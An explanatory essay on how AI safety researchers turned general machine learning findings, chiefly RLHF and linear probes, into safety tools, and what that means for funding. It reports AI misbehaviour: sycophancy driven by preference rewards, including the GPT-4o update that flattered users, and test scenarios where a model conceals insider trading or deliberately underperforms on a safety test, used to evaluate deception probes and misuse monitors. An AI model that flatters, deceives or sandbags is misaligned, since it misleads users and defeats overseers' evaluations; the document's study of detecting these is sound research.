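# How safety researchers turned general machine learning findings into safety tools, and what that implies for funding

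## The claim and how to test it

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. Many of its methods come from research that had other aims. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached small classifiers to the internal layers of image-recognition networks to see what each layer contributed and to diagnose networks that had gone wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses descendants of those classifiers on its chatbot Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks.

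People disagree about what produced that second use, and the answer affects where money should go. Perhaps curiosity-driven research proves useful in ways nobody can foresee, in which case funders should not ask researchers to explain its impact in advance. Or perhaps the finding became useful for safety only because somebody with a safety purpose adapted it, in which case funders should pay for that work too.

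### What goes on inside a network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps called layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds an offset to each sum, and applies a fixed rule to the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In symbols, it computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and f is the fixed rule. The numbers in h are called the layer's activations and are the input to the next layer. In a network that labels images, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each possible label.

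A good neural network rearranges the data from a picture, layer by layer, until a very simple calculation can identify what the picture shows. The intermediate layers add no information about the picture. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The image file's raw bytes contain everything needed to tell that a lion is there, but a person reading a printout of them couldn't work that out quickly enough to escape.

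Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. A program feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In reinforcement learning, the network tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward, instead of being compared with a correct answer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whoever defines the reward therefore decides what the system learns to do, sometimes by accident. For example, a chatbot rewarded only for pleasing its users may well learn to flatter them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, recounts that both reinforcement learning and backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the weight adjustments, were formalised in universities.

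A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Developers then train it further to hold a conversation or carry out tasks. At every layer, the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in a prompt. If each list has d entries and the prompt has n tokens, each layer produces a d × n table of activations. In large models, d is in the thousands.

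Those tables contain a lot of information about what the model is computing, but a person looking at them sees only raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. This lack of understanding is why research into how networks work internally keeps interesting people worried about safety, though plenty of people would do it simply because they enjoy it.

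### The dispute over curiosity

In the talk *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) used the story of Galileo to make the case for curiosity to researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks). In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own, and soon raised its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

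The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues more sharply that it is nearly impossible to state a theory of change, an account of how the work will improve the world, in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could not have given one for mechanics. If Ngo is right, a funder who insists on a theory of change will tend to turn away the work that matters most. Fashion is also a poor guide. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts recalls that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest topic in the field almost overnight in 2022, and he worries about doing damage by steering people away from a subject that later proves significant.

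Bau and Ngo were both responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which announced that a Google DeepMind team had turned from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks to working on problems that bear directly on safety. The team concedes that undirected exploration may find things a focused project would miss, and wants some of the field to continue it. But it also suspects that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

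Galileo's example doesn't fully support either side. His discoveries show what open-ended observation can bring, but the spyglass came from a spectacle-maker who wanted to sell it, and Galileo had to hear of it, see another use for it and grind much better lenses. The reply to Bau and Ngo depends on the role Galileo played. The claim is that findings sit in the literature until someone with a purpose looks for them, and that when the purpose is safety, that person has usually cared about safety already. Another commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected that curiosity also drove most of the progress in AI until commercial motives took over, so it helped create the danger as well as any remedies.

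### An attempt to count

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to quantify academia's contribution to AI safety. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They had made AI safety a priority partly because so few people worked on it; one 2017 estimate put the number below 100. Leech thought such counts left out academics whose ordinary work incidentally helps with safety. His classic example is robustness, since a system that random noise can reliably break is both unsafe and a poor product.

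He began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and filtered it:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make present systems safe. CS is the fraction of capability work that also counts as short-term safety work. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced systems. Leech then applied a deliberately harsh discount, counting a unit of this adjacent work as 80 per cent less effective than a unit aimed directly at the long-term problem.

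In an invented example where C is 90 per cent, S is 5 per cent and both overlaps are 10 per cent, the relevant share is 1.4 per cent, or 1,260 people out of 90,000. The discount reduces that to the equivalent of about 250. A 2019 round-up of the field that Leech cites covered some 110 researchers, so the example is consistent with his conclusion that even a small and heavily discounted share of academia can match the dedicated field. But the result is sensitive to the inputs, and if SL is 1 per cent instead of 10, the 250 falls to 25. Leech himself said that nobody should trust the model's average outputs, and that he was confident only that the contribution was notable.

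He supported the model with examples from academia, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour, and TAMER, a 2009 method in which a person trains a software agent by giving it feedback.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied in the first comment, giving Leech's picture of the relative contributions a probability of about 30 per cent. His main objection was that aligning advanced AI (getting its goals to match what people want) probably takes focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else will probably not be much help with some of the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated safety community did about 70 per cent of the work when weighted by value. That implied a much larger discount than 80 per cent, about 96 per cent with the invented inputs above. He also pointed out that Leech had listed, by Shlegeris's count,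 nine academic contributions over two decades, but had rated two results that the safety community produced in 2019 alone as more significant.

Leech answered that the nine were ones he had happened across, and he asked whether anyone could replace his headcount with a measure of value. Nobody in the thread had one. A commenter who signed as Vojta estimated the loss from working on a relevant topic without the safety problem in mind at perhaps 10 per cent, but said 98 per cent would not have surprised him much. That range is too wide to show whether Leech was too cautious or wrong.

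The exchange doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Shlegeris was talking about core problems, and catching would-be hackers with a filter is not obviously one of those, so his point might stand even if academia supplied half the tools now in use. Second, Leech's model adds the academics' contribution to the safety community's, as though either could do the job alone. If an academic finding helps only once a safety researcher has adapted it, and the safety researcher has nothing to adapt without the finding, the two contributions multiply. Asking which is larger then makes little sense, and it is more useful to know which is in short supply.

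### Translation

Leech thought that scientists often help with a problem inadvertently, and wrote that how often they inadvertently solve one deserved a separate post. The work that turns such help into a solution has no settled name. We call this work translation, which means choosing an existing finding, reworking it for a safety purpose and scaling it to current models. A translator is a researcher or team that does this. Translation starts with an undirected finding, a result that somebody obtained out of curiosity or to improve performance, without AI safety as the aim. It ends with a safety tool, a method that people use, or have seriously tried, to train, test, monitor or understand AI systems so that they do less harm.

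Choosing takes researchers' time, much of it spent on candidates that disappoint. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on one method before deciding that it did not justify the field's level of investment. Reworking requires original research, because the finding usually comes with the wrong data, the wrong target or a design that fails under the new conditions. Scaling requires computing power, engineers and access to the largest models, which few people outside the companies have. Training Kramár and colleagues' classifiers directly on long inputs, for example, would have raised the training cost more than tenfold.

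Deciding who counts as a translator requires a rule about motives, and a workable rule is to use the purpose that researchers state. Alain and Bengio wrote about understanding and diagnosing networks, so their paper counts as an undirected finding. Kramár and colleagues wrote about stopping misuse, so theirs counts as safety work. But researchers can have mixed motives, and the purpose they state can be incomplete or written to please a funder. Even Galileo is hard to classify. A reader objected that Galileo had wrestled with the great questions of astronomy for years and was hardly idling when he looked up, and Bau agreed and revised the passage.

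### Six questions and six cases

Six questions, put to the history of a tool, help to tell the two accounts apart.

1. What did the first researchers find, and what were they after?
2. How long did the finding wait before anyone put it to a safety use? A long wait may mean that nobody else was going to bother. It may also mean that models worth using it on did not exist yet.
3. Who took it up? If the original authors did, or colleagues with no interest in safety, the case for paying translators weakens.
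4. What had to change? A tool that worked almost as found owes little to translation.
5. What do developers use it for now?
6. Would it have come anyway? This is the counterfactual, what would have happened had the translators not done the work, and no record can show it directly. The best available evidence is indirect: other groups closing in on the same idea, or a company with a commercial reason to build the thing whatever it thought about safety.

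Five of the cases are tools that developers use or have seriously tried. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Linear probes, which developed from the 2016 classifiers, each use a weighted sum of a model's activations to detect one property. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls safety monitoring a common production use for probes. Sparse autoencoders represent activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The Google DeepMind team cut back on them, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as a valuable tool. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The fifth tool is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer.

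Starting from tools leaves out undirected findings that nobody translated and translations that failed early, so these five cases cannot show how often either kind of work succeeds. The sixth case, singular learning theory, is a partial check because funders backed a programme of work on it before it had produced any tool. The theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that some safety researchers hope will explain how networks develop during training.

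## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a person picking the better of two outputs from an AI system. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT. Most of the method's parts had been published years before safety researchers took them up, including one published 65 years earlier.

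### The ancestors

The oldest part of the method is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people have compared only in pairs. It gives each item a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely one item is to beat the other. The Elo system for rating chess players uses a similar idea. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to take about 76 per cent of the points in their games.

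Much later, researchers began teaching software agents (programs that act in an environment, such as a game) by reacting to their behaviour. In TAMER, the 2009 method that Leech cited, Brad Knox and Peter Stone had a trainer watch the agent and signal approval or disapproval as it acted. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) explains that TAMER assumes the trainer has a rule in mind that scores every action in every situation as −1, 0 or +1. The program estimates that rule from the signals and picks the action with the highest predicted score. This approach is attractive because judging a task is easier than doing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to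 match them.

Scoring single actions is awkward when the agent is, say, a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Between about 2011 and 2014, several groups instead used comparisons between stretches of behaviour, an approach called preference-based reinforcement learning. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues built a model of the preferences themselves. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used preferences to find a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Riad Akrour and colleagues inferred a reward function that could have produced the preferences. All of them wanted agents that people could teach without writing down a reward or demonstrating the task.

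Before deep learning, researchers in this area often used test problems that were tiny by later standards, such as two-dimensional grids and "mountain car", in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Akrour's group handled small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-designed features. Wilson's group ran its experiments with artificial judgements generated from its own statistical model instead of human ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the source of these descriptions, applied the approach to much larger problems.

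### How the 2017 method works

Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. Their introduction gives two reasons for the work. The first is to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to compute a suitable reward from a robot's sensors. The second is safety, as they connect badly specified rewards to concern about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. Judged by their stated purpose, they count as translators, though any robotics company would share the first reason.

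The method runs as a loop.

1. The agent acts in a simulated environment, at first more or less at random, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and marks one as better, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell.
3. The reward model, itself a neural network, learns from all the answers so far to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour.
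4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much of that predicted reward as it can.
5. The program chooses new pairs of clips to ask about. It keeps an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, and draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. The person sees the pairs on which the three disagree most.

The Bradley–Terry model does its work in the third step. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

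P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so P is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. The reward model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they pick the second, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training changes the weights more, to bring the two totals closer together. P depends only on the gap between the totals, so 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent.

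Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for human error. The unadjusted formula implies that people almost never choose wrongly when one clip is far better, but people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate however obvious the answer is. With totals ten points apart, one mistake would produce a loss of about 10 and badly distort the model. They therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which caps the loss at about 3.

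### What it achieved

The main experiments tested whether an agent that never saw the true score could do as well as one that did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were nearly enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 comparisons from an automatic judge that always chose by the true score, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the score itself. The researchers suspect that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour leading up to success, which makes a task easier to learn.

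Seven Atari games, for which human judges supplied 5,500 comparisons, were harder. With comparisons from the automatic judge, the agent came close to the results of ordinary training on Pong and BeamRider, but not on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human judges, it couldn't pass the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learned little from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

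"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes training behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour.

Asking people to compare the pairs on which the reward models disagreed made results worse on some tasks, and the researchers call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model for Pong sometimes learned only part of what made for good play. The agent optimised that part, so it avoided losing points without trying to win any and played endless rallies.

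"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" takes its basic approach from Akrour's group and its way of asking for comparisons from Wilson's. Compared with all earlier work, it gives its "key contribution" as "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". To do this, the researchers replaced hand-written features with neural networks and showed people short clips instead of the complete runs that Akrour's group had used. The clips let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Human judgement was no longer the obstacle, since 5,000 comparisons cost an estimated $36 in wages at the US minimum rate, against about $25 for the computing.

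### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many working on alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had considered using only artificial feedback, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would make the result more compelling. He expected the simple version of the method to fail eventually, since people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. But nobody could study those failures, or test more elaborate remedies, until the simple version worked.

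He had planned from the start to move on to language models. A prototype in mid-2017 used an older type of network and didn't look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was even more convinced that the problem should be studied in language models. He started a larger team in 2018.

That team's first results appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), which adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style in which the model continued text. Summarising took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because hurried raters could quickly see that a copied sentence was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues got better results in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), where raters preferred the model's summaries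 of Reddit posts to ones that people had written.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, then trained a reward model on human rankings of the model's answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison slightly overstates the reward model's effect, since the written answers supplied part of the gain, but it showed that a modest amount of human judgement could do more for users than a hundredfold increase in size. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

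### Its place in training now

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the methods that have replaced InstructGPT's three steps as the standard recipe. In 2023 Meta trained Llama 2 over several rounds with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For Llama 3 a year later, it used a reward model only to filter candidate answers, then applied direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put most of the effort for its R1 model into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models and then train one general model to match them, token by token.

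Preference training is still one of several components in these recipes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI combines them. The company first trains a model to imitate good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with many reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

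Developers also now rely less on human feedback. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Many new teams avoid the expense of collecting human preferences by using judgements from another AI model or a ready-made reward model. They still use a learned stand-in for human judgement, as the 2017 method did. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't need that stand-in, though the textbook treats RLHF as its precursor.

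### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, is the failure that researchers most often trace to preference training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model had flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

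OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but a small trial suggested users liked it, and OpenAI released it. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who had led the work of putting RLHF into OpenAI's products. He thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

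Paid raters have a milder form of the same bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of comparison data from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a bias gets from the raters into the model. In an idealised version of the training, the chance of each answer changes according to

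new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Take a user who has made a mistake, and a model that goes along with it 20 per cent of the time. Suppose the reward model scores every agreeable answer one point above every correction. With β at 1, the weight on agreement becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, against 0.8 for correction, so the model now agrees 40 per cent of the time. With β at 2 it agrees 65 per cent of the time. A model that starts out confident of the facts, and agrees only 1 per cent of the time, rises to less than 3 per cent when β is 1.

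So a small bias in the reward can do a lot of damage where the model is unsure. It is less obvious that raters produce this bias, because a Bradley–Terry reward averages log-odds, which gives strong preferences extra weight. Suppose that in nine of ten equally common comparisons, 55 per cent of raters choose the agreeable answer, and in the tenth, 95 per cent reject it. A reward model that can fit these preferences exactly will favour correction overall.

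To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic replies, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentatively suggested wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeable replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeable replies had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

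The reward favoured the truth on most of the prompts, which fits OpenAI's report that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. But RLHF can still increase sycophancy on average, and a model that had been through full RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it.

The proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a user's false belief. In the worked example, a one-point penalty would exactly cancel the effect. The fix requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only imply their views, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

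### The dispute over its net effect

Some people who worry about AI think this work did more harm than good. Companies can sell a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult its users, and the sales pay for larger models. On this view, the safety researchers removed an obstacle that had been slowing the industry.

Christiano still defends the work. He writes that researchers learn more about how training on human judgements will fail by building the system and studying it than by arguing in the abstract, and that most audiences won't listen to speculation about the failures of something nobody has built. Several more ambitious proposals need the same machinery, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. As for the harm, he thought in early 2023 that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits, since imitating good answers worked nearly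 as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. His wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared, replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he said was nearly the only difference from GPT-3. Christiano answered that the free chat interface mattered more, that the underlying model had also improved, and that training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

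One imperfect natural experiment involves two similar OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences in side-by-side comparisons. But other commenters noted that the models might also differ in their underlying data, and OpenAI had used human ratings to train both, so comparing them can't show what a model without human feedback would have been like.

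The other case was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable. He took it as an example of what companies could do without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Still, Sydney points to a weakness in Christiano's case. Average quality on ordinary questions, where the davinci models were close, reveals little about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, and a company's reputation depends on that behavior.

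Habryka and Christiano resolved part of their disagreement over size by comparing definitions. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Neither based his estimate on a measurement. Habryka was more troubled that Google and Microsoft had begun to race.

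Another commenter objected to this defence, arguing that the safety researchers' work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The reply is sound, but it links the benefits to the harm, because the bigger the head start safety researchers gained, the more they may have sped up the industry.

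Safety researchers probably brought the 2017 result forward by a few years at most. Deep networks only learned to play Atari games from the screen between 2013 and 2015, so before then researchers had little to scale preference-based reinforcement learning up to. Others were also close to the result. Zhang and colleagues describe Deep TAMER, which extended Knox and Stone's method to deep networks in 2018. Its lead author, Garrett Warnell, worked at the US Army Research Laboratory.

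It is harder to judge whether others would have applied RLHF to language models without safety researchers. Google had a capable chat model, LaMDA, by early 2022 and had trained it without RLHF. Habryka observed that before ChatGPT, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own version of RLHF except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from the same OpenAI circle. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good, but Schulman had safety motives of his own. Habryka said that RLHF teams with no such connection would be better evidence. Meta's work on Llama 2 looks like an example, but it appeared eight months after ChatGPT had shown other companies what the method could do.

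## Linear probes, from a diagnostic to a misuse monitor

A linear probe detects one property from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Safety researchers kept this basic method but changed its purpose from studying networks to catching misuse. RLHF was a different kind of adaptation, in which they applied older methods to much larger models for the same purpose as before.

### Measuring each layer

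Alain and Bengio wanted to know how an image-recognition network gets from pixels to an answer. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer before it to arrange the data in a way that weighted sums can separate into categories. Training does not directly push the earlier layers to do this. They asked how well a linear classifier would do if it used the output of one of those earlier layers instead.

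To find out, they ran labelled pictures through a trained network, whose weights stayed fixed, and recorded the activations h at one layer. The probe has its own weights W and offsets b. It computes a score for each category, Wh + b, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible. The probe's error on new pictures shows how easily a linear classifier can identify the category from that layer's activations.

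Training the probe doesn't change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Training a linear classifier also can't get stuck in a poor solution, so a high error reflects the layer rather than bad luck in training.

The researchers tested linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99 per cent of the pictures wrong. The error was 94 per cent after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers, 77 per cent after the eighth, and 31 per cent after the last. It fell at every block but one, where it rose by one point. The researchers were surprised by how steadily the error fell, since the training did not require it to.

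Probes could also find faults in a network. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network with 128 layers, far too many for its task of reading handwritten digits, and added a shortcut around the first half. The shortcut made the network trainable, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the layers it skipped.

Two other points in the paper mattered later. In a small untrained network, the random early layers cut a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent, so a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. The researchers also noted that a probe's labels need not be the categories the network was trained on, so an experimenter could choose labels to test for information about any factor.

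### Probing in language research

Language researchers had the same idea at about the same time, so the method didn't depend on one paper. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first such studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning. A year later, another group probed a machine-translation system to see how much syntax it had learned without being taught any. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2016 to 2019 as the years when this work flourished.

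Researchers soon found that probes could easily reach high accuracy, but that the result was hard to interpret. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe had found something in the network or had learned the task for itself. They measured a probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, in which it gives each word one of 45 labels such as noun or verb. They compared this with its accuracy on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

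On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the random one, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26 points. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra power added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the random one, which means it mostly helped the probe memorise. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes when the aim is to learn about the network.

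A second problem is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 82.9 per cent for a matching network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word embeddings the networks started with. When the researchers started that type of network from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 61 per cent.

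These warnings matter less for a monitor than for a scientific explanation. An engineer who wants to stop cyberattacks doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information the probe detects, as long as the probe classifies conversations correctly in use. But a probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the property in its training examples. It will then fail when one appears without the other, so safety researchers had to test their probes on data unlike the training data.

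### New labels and unfamiliar tests

Changing the labels is simple in principle, but a probe for deception needs examples of a model deceiving and examples of it being honest. Large collections of real cases don't exist, so researchers have to create examples.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained early classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) recount in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes failed on simple variations, such as sentences containing "not".

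In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, tried a different design on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta. As Bajwa and Poesio describe it, the training examples come in pairs. One prompt describes the model as an honest assistant and the other as a deceptive one. In both, a user asks for a fact and the reply is the same true statement, cut off before the end. The probe uses only activations from the reply, because those from the instruction would reveal which prompt the model was given. The two replies are identical, so any difference between their activations should come from whether the model is set to finish the sentence honestly or dishonestly.

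The Apollo researchers then tested their probes on quite different situations, including one where a model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety test. In a third, the model played characters with a reason to lie, and the best kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.964.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

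Bajwa and Poesio used the same method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion. Their probe scored 1.000 on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but 0.706 on the role-playing test. They think the smaller model is the most likely reason their result fell so far short of Apollo's. Testing the probe only on familiar kinds of examples would have missed this weakness.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) aimed more broadly to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They preferred probes to sparse autoencoders, which recent work had suggested were unreliable for monitoring.

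The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the training examples. When they asked for examples directly, the results contained too many words that gave away the stakes. So they had it invent pairs of situations first, then write messages for each situation in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded messages if GPT-4o rated the stakes as middling or was unsure of them, or if a simple word-counting program could classify the messages too easily.

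The test data came from six existing collections that looked very different, including real conversations with chatbots, medical records and messages about mental health. The best probes, again on Llama-3.3-70B, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across these collections. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same job, using about a millionth of the computation. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved its performance further.

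The filtering did not remove every shortcut. One probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and stopped doing so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. This is less worrying because people who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them.

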